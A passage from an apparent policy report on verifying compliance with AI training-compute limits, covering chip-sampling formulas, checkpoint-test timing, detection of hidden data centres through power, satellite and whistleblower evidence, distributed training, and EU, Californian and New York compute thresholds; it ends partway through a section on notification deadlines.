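The training records are the weakest part of the design. A developer could invent a legal history for an illegal model, and researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking such records. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and data when a run starts. A cheater would then have to forge a history before the fingerprint it must lead to exists. It is unclear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, which has become more important since 2023, because the model produces much of the training data during the run.

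A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce. Developers now often continue training from an existing checkpoint, so the rule would probably have to allow this and count the computing used to produce the checkpoint toward the run's total.

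### The sampling formula

The number of chips that inspectors need to sample depends on the chance q that one randomly chosen chip provides evidence:

q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

H is the size of the run in FLOP and a is the number of operations a chip can do per day, so H/a is the number of chip-days the run takes. Dividing by the run's length T in days gives the smallest number of chips that could finish it in that time. Dividing by C, the number of chips the developer owns, gives the share of its chips that took part. The factor in brackets is the chance that a participating chip logged the model at least once between two inspection rounds. Here f is the average number of logs per day, and Tm is the number of days between rounds.

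If inspectors sample s chips, the chance that none provides evidence is (1 − q)^s. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the desired probability of detection, gives the total number of chips to sample. A run that lasts for several inspection periods gives inspectors several tries, so they can spread the total over T/Tm rounds. The number per round is

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × Tm/T

Shavit assumes that chips always run at their peak rate, which is cautious because a real run would need more chips and leave more evidence. The formula also needs a margin above the legal threshold. Logs from before a run reaches the threshold don't show that the run exceeded it, because the developer could have stopped there. If the threshold is H, the formula covers only runs of at least 2H, and the evidence comes from the part above H. A government that wants to cover all runs above 10^26 FLOP can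 set H to 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to sample per year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. It assumes H100s that each make one log every ten days on average, and a developer who spreads the run over a year. The last three rows are projections of larger models.

| Size of run | If the developer owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
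|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

Large runs are easy to catch because they occupy a large share of the chips. Shavit also estimated what it would take to monitor the whole world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take around 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, 23 inspectors would be enough (own calculation). Neither figure includes the people who would check the training records.

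Using fewer chips for longer only slightly reduces a developer's chance of being caught. A sample of a given size is less likely to include a chip from the run, but inspectors have time for more rounds of sampling before the run ends. In the cases that Shavit examined, making a run up to 100 times longer reduced the probability of detection by less than 5%. If the original run used a fifth of all the developer's chips, for example, the probability would fall from 90% to about 87% (own calculation).

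### Short runs leave more evidence

Shavit proved that a developer also gains nothing by using more chips for less time, even though many of those chips would never log the run. The run still takes the same number of chip-days, so the expected number of logs is the same, but more chips hold at least one log.

We applied the formula to a 10^26 FLOP run by a developer with a million H100s. We assumed that the chips ran at peak speed, that there were 0.1 logs per chip per day, and that inspectors made a single round of inspections after the run and counted any log from it as evidence.

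| Length of run | Chips used | Chips with at least one log | Sample for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 12,900 | 12,900 | 178 |
| 30 days | 38,600 | 36,700 | 62 |
| 9 days | 128,600 | 76,300 | 29 |
| 3 days | 385,800 | 100,000 | 22 |

At 40% utilisation, the 90-day run would require only about 70 samples and the nine-day run 11. If only logs from the second half of the run counted as evidence, the 90-day run would require 180 samples at peak speed and the nine-day run 48 (own calculation).

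These samples are meant to find a disguised run on chips the inspectors know about. If the developer truthfully declares which chips it is using, inspectors can sample only those. Sampling three chips would then give them a 93% chance of finding a log from the nine-day run (own calculation). It is harder to check what the model is and what it can do.

### Finding a violation in time

To catch a developer before it completes a forbidden run, Shavit would lower the detection threshold to a fraction of H and sample chips on a rolling basis. On the assumptions above, inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding a log by the halfway point need to sample about five chips a day for a 90-day run and 20 a day for a nine-day run (own calculation).

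Inspecting twenty chips a day adds up to 7,300 a year, which would take seven or eight inspectors at Shavit's rate. Staffing is therefore a smaller problem than the time left after a discovery. If the discovery comes halfway through a nine-day run, inspectors have four and a half days to get the training records, check them and obtain an order to stop.

Checking the records can take longer than that. If a developer has faked a tenth of its training history, inspectors need to retrain 22 randomly chosen segments to have a 90% chance of hitting a fake one. In a 10^26 FLOP run of 350,000 steps, retraining 22 segments of 100 steps each would take about 18 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s, or two days on 10,000 (own calculation, at 40% utilisation and assuming that retraining always exposes a fake). A government that wants to halt short runs would need a large trusted cluster ready in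 advance.

Inspectors also need the developer to commit to its records while training is under way. In *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, the company doing the training posts hashes of its saved states only after it finishes, so an audit can prove cheating but cannot prevent the run. *SciCheck* (2026), which lets scientists check each other's models, requires a commitment after every epoch, or full pass through the data. The checker then chooses segments using a random number generated after the commitment, and the scientist can delete the rest.

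A developer that pretrains a language model on mostly fresh text makes only about one pass through the data, so *SciCheck*'s schedule would again put the commitment at the end of the run. The developer would have to commit more often, perhaps after every 1% of the planned computation. For a nine-day run, that means about once every two hours (own calculation).

### Monthly visits and compute triggers

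Fixed monthly inspections work for a 90-day run, which gets about three visits. A nine-day run that starts on a random date has only a 30% chance of any visit and a 15% chance of one in its first half (own calculation). A developer that knows the schedule can start the day after a visit and finish three weeks before the next. To guarantee a visit in the first half of every nine-day run, inspectors would have to come at least every four and a half days. For the two-day run that Colossus 2 could in theory complete, they would have to come every day.

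The alternative is to tie each check to the amount of computing done. The developer might have to submit a checkpoint after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the declared FLOP. Every run would then get three checks at the same stages of training, 22.5 days apart in a 90-day run and just over two days apart in a nine-day run.

According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, rules based on training compute currently depend on developers to report the FLOP they use, because no technical way to verify training exists. Inspectors who know the number of chips can at least calculate the earliest date on which a run could reach the compute level that triggers an inspection. A 10^26 FLOP run on 320,000 H100s would use a quarter of its compute in 2.3 days at 40% utilisation, or in 0.9 days at peak speed (own calculation). Inspectors who did not trust the reported utilisation would have to be ready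 at the earlier time.

A trigger should also stop the run until the inspectors approve the next stage. Otherwise, the developer could submit a checkpoint and finish training before anyone tested it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals for training that can start only after all the required parties have signed with cryptographic keys. If the run also needed new signatures at each trigger, a missing signature would stop it without a separate order.

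### How long checkpoint tests take

A test that takes E days and starts when a fraction x of the run is complete will finish by the end of the run only if the whole run lasts at least E/(1 − x) days. This assumes that training continues at a steady pace during the test.

With enough chips, automated tests could finish within a day, even on a large set of long tasks (own calculation). At 100 tokens per second, a model writes a million tokens in less than three hours, and many copies can work on different tasks at once. If a training run lasts two days or more, a one-day test that starts at the halfway point would finish by the end of the run.

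Tests that depend on people take longer. Experts may need several attempts to find the best way to get a dangerous answer out of a model, and a trial that measures how much the model helps novices has to wait for the novices to do the work. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning is a rough guide to how long serious safety work can take, although the company spent part of that time fixing weaknesses. A two-week evaluation that starts a quarter of the way through a run would finish before the run ends only if the run lasted at least 19 days. If it started halfway through, the run would have to last at least 28 days (own calculation). A nine-day run would end before the evaluation did, even if the evaluation started on the first day.

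A mandatory hold solves this problem, but the company may have to pay for idle chips. At $2.74 per chip-hour, renting 320,000 H100s for two weeks costs $295 million, which is more than the run itself costs. Renting 32,000 costs $29 million (own calculation). The loss is much smaller if the company can use the chips for other work during the hold.

Even with a two-week hold, a nine-day run ends after 23 days, sooner than an uninterrupted 90-day run. A developer in a hurry might therefore accept the hold in exchange for permission to train quickly. Inspectors would have as much time for testing as in a longer run, provided the developer could not secretly continue training elsewhere.

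### What an unfinished model reveals

A half-trained model can already be very capable. Compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a leading run that is half complete has used about as much compute as the leading runs of five months earlier. After a quarter of the run, the gap is about ten months (own calculation). Better algorithms would make the gaps in capability shorter than these gaps in compute. But a checkpoint may be weaker than its compute suggests, because developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, which improves the model. Inspectors could correct for this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with a falling learning rate.

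Loss improves slowly in the later part of a run. Shavit cites research suggesting that it falls at best with the logarithm of compute, and argues that failing to detect a run that uses less than twice the permitted compute may therefore have limited consequences. By the same reasoning, the loss at the halfway point should be a good guide to the final loss. But Shavit also notes that researchers cannot reliably forecast capabilities from trends in loss, and that some capabilities seem to appear only in the largest runs.

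A test in the middle of a training run is most useful when it shows that the model can already do something dangerous, because the finished model will probably be at least as good at it. A model that passes might still learn to do it later in the run, so a pass justifies continuing to the next check but not releasing the finished model.

Pretraining checkpoints are also hard to test because they are base models, which may not follow instructions well, so inspectors could underestimate them by only asking questions. Shavit's list of properties that inspectors could test includes how well a model performs after further training on a particular task. Brief training of this kind measures the model's abilities more accurately, but it lengthens the evaluation and requires access to the model's parameters.

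Triggers based on compute also need adjusting for reinforcement learning, which can use so little of the total compute that triggers at equal FLOP intervals all fall within pretraining. Inspectors could add a check when reinforcement learning starts and set smaller intervals for the rest of training.

### Readiness of the tools

Governments could send inspectors to declared data centres today, but most of the technology for verifying what happens inside the chips is still in development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections, power monitoring and methods of classifying workloads as ready to deploy, but proof of training and on-chip compute meters as still needing research. A government could already confirm that a site has the declared chips and that they are busy, but it would have trouble proving which model they are training.

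Shavit's design needs chips whose built-in software can interrupt the chip, read its memory and sign the logs, and whose hardware refuses to run altered versions of that software. Shavit warned in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold lacked the necessary security, and that owners might be unable to add it. The design must also exempt some chips because inspectors have no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing.

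In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent verification methods, three technical and three based on people. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need the least preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. They found that some security features are already common in AI chips, but they expect that insecure chips may still need replacing, and they see a serious problem in trusting chipmakers.

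Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as using thousands of chips for multiple months. A nine-day run on 320,000 chips falls outside that definition, even though it can train the same model as a longer run on fewer chips. Short runs are a particular problem for methods that rely on people, because a worried employee has only days to report a run while it can still be stopped.

More recent designs try to avoid relying on the chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes attaching simple devices called network taps to existing hardware to record the traffic between machines. The developer keeps the recordings and gives inspectors only hashes of them. Inspectors later choose random samples to be checked in a secure environment. The aim is to install the system in weeks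 or months for less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware.

One of Cankaya's example rules would require developers to report AI systems during training and commit to a hash of every checkpoint. This would help inspectors check the history of an unfinished run. However, inspectors cannot test a model using only its hash, so a rule on checkpoint testing would also have to give them access to the checkpoint itself in a secure environment.

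False alarms would be a particular problem in short runs. Cankaya points out that a failed check may result from cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. The two sides would need to agree on a procedure for finding the cause, with more disclosure at each stage. If the investigation takes two weeks, a nine-day run will be over before anyone knows whether there was a violation, unless the rules require training to stop in the meantime.

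Inspectors also need to know that a declared site is doing no other training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data going in and out of a cluster. This aims to prove that the operator ran no undeclared work there, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still need the training records and checkpoint tests to determine whether the declared work was legal, and different methods for hidden sites.

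Some of these ideas are being tested in small pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo says it is combining network taps with a method that checks calculations by repeating them, using a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects use far less hardware than the clusters that could finish a leading training run in days.

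Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the underlying data. Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that recent policy studies still consider them impractical at that scale, but they dispute this assessment.

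On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. David does not claim to be an expert, but expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

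Much of the current verification effort aims to show that chips are only running inference, the use of finished models, and not training at all. Lui (2026) argues against putting most resources into this approach in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*. Checking that a training run stays within a FLOP limit is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. Inspections during a run are useful only under an agreement that sets such a limit, because a complete ban on training leaves no legal runs to inspect.

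## Detecting training at undeclared sites

Chip samples and checkpoint tests work only at sites that inspectors know about, so inspectors first have to find any undeclared site where a developer is training a forbidden model. Some signs of training depend on its speed. A faster run needs more chips at once, so it draws more power, gives off more heat and fills a larger building. Other signs build up over time, including the energy used, the number of repairs and the chance that someone who knows about the project will talk.

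In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warnings to be reliable and early, meaning before a country has gained any meaningful advantage from a violation. Of the ten methods they list, a country can use five alone: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others are inspections that need the other country's permission, and two depend on special features in the chips. How early each method can give a warning depends on the length of the training run.

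### Power and duration

The table shows how much power the 10^26 FLOP run would need at different speeds. It assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and 1.4 kW per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling (own calculation). The last column uses an average of 1.2 kW per American household, from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

| Length of run | H100s | Power | Households using the same power |
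|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4,000 | 5.6 MW | 4,600 |
| One year | 7,900 | 11 MW | 9,300 |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 38,000 |
| Nine days | 320,000 | 450 MW | 375,000 |

The run uses about 97 gigawatt-hours of energy at every speed, so an agency that saw only annual electricity totals could not tell the nine-day run from the one-year run. It needs at least daily data. The number of repairs also depends on the number of chips multiplied by the running time. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need about one technician visit per year, which comes to roughly 500 visits for the whole run at any speed (own calculation).

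The figure of 1.4 kW is reasonable for a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 MW for 199,000 H100-equivalents before cooling, or about 1.2 kW each. Parshall uses about 1.6 kW for small sites with ordinary air conditioning. But the most efficient newer hardware needs roughly half as much power for the same computing, and training with 8-bit numbers can halve that again. With both, the 90-day run would draw around 11 MW instead of 45 (own calculation). An agency that looked only for the loads in the table could miss the run.

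### How obsolescence limits a slow run

A developer could reduce the power further by training for longer, up to the economic limit on run length. Parshall puts that limit at about four and a half months at today's rates of progress. Under a strict treaty the limit would rise to about two years, because Parshall assumes that chips would improve by only 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, and that spending would grow by 3%.

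An agreement that slows AI progress therefore makes slow covert runs more worthwhile, and inspectors have to plan for a search that lasts years. A run could also last longer than two years, since at the treaty rates a four-year run would still get about three quarters as much effective computing as a run of the best length (own calculation).

### Tracking the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They expect hidden sites to be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let many sites train a model together. Chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that three firms produce the memory that AI chips need, TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and ASML alone makes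 the machines that print them.

The simplest form of tracking is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed access. Remote tracking could raise an alarm faster, as soon as a chip moved or stopped replying. The chip would reply to servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. This requires new chips or an added processor, secure enough that nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

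Finding the chips that companies have already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed deal between the United States and China, cites a more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

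Even 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 missing chips. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in under ten days, but they would need more than 400 MW (own calculation). A site using that much power would be very hard to hide.

The record of American export controls suggests that tracking chips through paperwork is slow and incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, considers its own count of diverted chips almost certainly too low. Customs and financial records can provide useful leads, but often too late to stop a training run that lasts a few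 weeks. A register that followed every chip from the factory should do better.

### Satellite images

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that these features are recognisable in commercial images with 50-centimetre resolution, at least for sites of 50 to 100 MW or more.

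Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. At that size, a data centre has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth as large has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from one automated classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out that a determined developer could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

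If satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, a 10^26 FLOP run at a single site using H100s would have to last more than 13 months to stay below 10 MW. With efficient new chips and 8-bit arithmetic, a little over three months would be enough (own calculation). A limit that seems safe for H100s may therefore already be too high.

Satellites are most useful for detecting fast runs, because building the site takes much longer than training the model. According to Epoch AI, data centres come online in stages over months or years, and images show when workers clear the land and put roofs on the buildings. Analysts could notice a 450 MW site long before its nine-day run began. The Federation of American Scientists compared images with company statements for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, and found that announced timelines did not always match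 the visible construction.

It is much harder to tell from space what a site is doing. Ordinary images can't show the chips inside a building. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that it says reveals near-real-time activity at a large data centre in Texas. The owner of that site mines bitcoin, which also produces a lot of heat. A thermal image can show that a site is busy, but investigators have to find out by other means whether it is training a model. For a nine-day run, that investigation has to be well under way before training starts.

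### Electricity records

Electricity records can reveal far smaller sites if the grid operator cooperates and its data are reliable. Parshall considers a site with 16 H100s, the most computing that one draft treaty would allow in a single unregistered cluster. Such a site draws about 26 kW at the meter around the clock, as much as 20 homes. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, and most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of buildings averaging more than 50 kW, fewer than 1% typically had a monthly average above 90% of their peak.

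About 85% of American commercial meters already record use every hour or every 15 minutes. A month of such data would be enough to apply Parshall's test, which is quick enough for a one-year run and probably for a 90-day one. A nine-day run would end before a month of data had been collected, but detecting a new load of 450 MW would hardly require a statistical test.

Utilities have a good record of finding such hidden loads. The utility in Sacramento, California, flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, about a seventh of the load of a 16-chip site. Malaysia's power company used smart meters to detect 5,133 thefts from 2021 to 2025. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, enough for eight or nine training runs of 10^26 FLOP (own calculation). The province's utility compared the power entering each part of the network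 with the amounts on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

These cases involved private customers and a utility that wanted to catch them. A government hiding its own training run could falsify the records or refuse to share them. Parshall assumes the data are trustworthy and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Checking customers' meters also raises legal and privacy questions, which differ between countries.

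Once investigators suspect a site, a faster power meter may help them find out what it is doing. Training alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and its power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. From five minutes of data, it recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

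They also tested eight kinds of disguise. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. A 90-day run would therefore take 174 to 330 days on the same chips (own calculation).

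This is more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's 2024 view that it would probably be difficult to classify a determined state's computing from its power use. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data, and other machines with a similar cycle can trigger their detector. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day, monitoring 1,325 sites would produce more than one false alarm a day (own calculation). Inspectors could handle that number if they could enter the sites quickly.

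### Searching at random

A small site that shares a meter with a much larger business may not stand out in electricity records. For such sites, Parshall calculates how many random inspections a year the United States would need to find at least one site of a hidden training run within two years. The table gives the central estimates for the case that is hardest for inspectors.

| Size of run | For 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
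|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33,100 | 40,000 | 52,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5,350 | 6,750 | 9,780 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,220 |

The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the programme would be practical for runs of 10^26 FLOP and above. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. The figures hold only if inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit. If they recognised only half, they would need about twice as many visits (own calculation).

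Based on Parshall's figures, inspectors making 6,750 visits a year would have a 31% chance of finding a two-year run of 10^26 FLOP in its first 90 days and a 78% chance in its first year (own calculation). Finishing sooner would not help the developer much, because a 90-day run would need about eight times as many sites of the same size. The chance of discovery before the end would be about 95%, the same as for the two-year run.

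Inspectors have an even chance of finding a site by the time 23% of the run is complete, whether the run lasts two years or 90 days. That leaves them about 18 months to respond in the two-year run, but only ten weeks in the 90-day run (own calculation). They still have to find the other sites.

A 95% chance of detection may not deter everyone. Parshall uses a simple rule in which a developer breaks the agreement if the expected gain from success exceeds the expected penalty. At 95%, the gain has to be more than 19 times the penalty (own calculation). A state might think the gain was that large if it expected a forbidden model to give it a decisive military advantage.

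### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A person who knows about a project can reveal its purpose, which a satellite image or a power reading usually cannot. Baker and colleagues' three people-based methods are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews. Two of their technical methods, network taps and power sensors, can monitor only chips that inspectors have already located, so people are especially important for finding the rest. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust, so they treat them only as a supplement.

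There is little evidence on how well people-based methods would detect a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews because both have strong precedents. Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator, which pays people who report violations. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. Employees of a secret state project would find it much harder to contact a regulator. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that staff don't have to initiate contact.

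The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about a run and for how long. If 200 people know and each has a 0.3% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 70% over two years, 45% over one year, 14% over 90 days and 1.5% over nine days (own calculation, with invented inputs). However, the people who build the site could also report it before training starts. If the same 200 people had known for a year beforehand, the chance of a report by the end of a nine-day run would be 46%. A faster run also needs more chips and probably more staff, which would raise the chance further.

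Intelligence agencies can look for a project at any stage, and they may not need the other country's cooperation. But their findings are hard for third parties to check. An agency may also be reluctant to reveal its source, and the resulting delay could use up much of the time available to stop a short training run.

### Training spread over distant sites

A developer could also divide a run among several sites, which weakens every detection method that relies on finding one large building or electrical load. Ordinary training would then be very slow, because the sites would have to exchange results at every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this communication by giving each site its own copy of the model. The sites train separately for many steps and then combine the changes to their copies. Combining them every 50 steps cuts the total traffic between sites about fiftyfold.

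The original method still made faster sites wait for slower ones. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that removes most of this waiting. A central system combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, and a group that fails can catch up later. In a simulation of failures among 1.2 million chips, splitting them into 16 groups raised the share of useful work from 58% to 93%. The actual training tests used only thousands of chips, and the models performed about as well as ones trained in the ordinary way. Companies have a legitimate reason to develop the technique because it protects large runs against breakdowns.

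The largest public tests of distributed training are still much smaller than leading training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one test in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) discusses the larger Covenant-72B. Rahman finds that efficiency falls as the number of sites grows, and recommends chip tracking and whistleblowing as countermeasures. A model with 72 billion parameters would need about 230 trillion training tokens to use 10^26 FLOP, about seven times DeepSeek's 33 trillion (own calculation).

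The loss of efficiency at that scale is uncertain because nobody has published a test large enough to settle it. Parshall modified Rahman's simulator and found a much smaller loss. In the modified version, spreading a 10^26 FLOP run over more than 100 sites takes only about 6% more computing, which would lengthen a 90-day run to 95 days on the same chips. If efficiency fell by half instead, the run would take 180 days (own calculations).

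A treaty can make this kind of training harder. The draft that Parshall examines also limits the memory of unregistered clusters, and so the size of the model that each can hold. The memory limit raises the number of 16-chip sites needed from 131 to 298 for a 10^26 FLOP run, and from about 1,300 to almost 34,000 for a 10^27 FLOP run. With that many sites, ten random inspections a year would be enough for a 95% chance of finding one within two years. Each site also needs space, electrical work and repairs, so more people might notice something odd.

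*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale. It also cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling all of it would be unrealistic. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. They are more hopeful about controlling new chips. If every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

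## Laws that count total compute, computing rate or days

Chip sampling and power monitoring would mostly serve agreements that do not exist yet. Existing laws rely on developers to report their own large models, and they define a large model mainly by its total training compute. The European, Californian and New York laws set no limit on how fast a developer may train. A developer who trains a model in nine days instead of 90 has the same legal duties but may finish training before some of the deadlines.

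### Current thresholds

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable.

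These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's turnover would be nearly $1 billion at its revenue rate in the first half of 2026 (own calculation).

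California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer of such a model must publish basic information about it by the day of release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about half a percent of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at current rental prices (own calculation).

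The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition as California's law. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it found no federal standard for reporting AI incidents at that time. President Trump had already ordered measures against state AI laws, including possible lawsuits, so the future of both laws is uncertain.

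| Rule | Threshold | Report tied to training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in total | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | Enforced since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations in total | None before release | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations in total | Company details, before development | Takes effect in January 2027 |
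| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations in total, or a cluster capable of 10^20 per second | Reports on training plans and on clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Total compute and computing rate

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers calculate training compute from the number of chips, their peak rate and utilisation, and the time in use, so a faster run on more chips counts the same as a slower run on fewer. Operations count equally at any numerical precision. A developer who switches H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore nearly halve the length of a run without changing the amount of compute counted under the guidelines.

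The United States briefly had a rule that depended on computing speed. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required them to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a fast network.

A cluster of that size, about 100,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in 11.6 days at its peak rate, or in 29 days at 40% utilisation (own calculation). To finish such a run in nine days, a developer would need 320,000 H100s and would have to report the cluster when acquiring it, before any training. Finishing it in 90 days would take only 32,000 H100s, too few for the cluster rule to apply. In 90 days, a cluster just below the limit could train a model with three times the order's compute threshold for models (own calculation).

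A lower rate threshold would cover slower runs. To include a 10^26 FLOP run that lasts a year, it would have to apply to clusters as small as 7,900 H100s. Many clusters of that size do ordinary commercial work, so a regulator would receive many reports unrelated to training large models.

Rate thresholds are even less suitable for specialised models. The order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform that many operations in about three days (own calculation).

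The order's definition of a cluster also let developers stay below the cluster reporting threshold by splitting chips between sites. Two linked sites of 60,000 H100s each could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 24 days, plus any time lost to distributed training, and neither site would be large enough to report (own calculation).

A fixed limit on computing rate also goes out of date. The largest known AI site was at the limit in September 2024, and Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times that capacity.

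A law could instead cover every training run longer than, say, 30 days. This would be a mistake, because a developer could avoid the law by buying more chips to shorten the run. Such a rule would have covered Falcon-180B, which took 180 days, but not a nine-day run with 26 times as much compute (own calculation).

### When the clock starts

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition covers planned compute. Developers allocate chips before a large pretraining run, so the guidelines tell them to estimate total compute before it starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold.

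The legal deadline for the notice therefore depends on when the developer knows its plan. These are the deadlines for a 10^26 FLOP run (own calculation).

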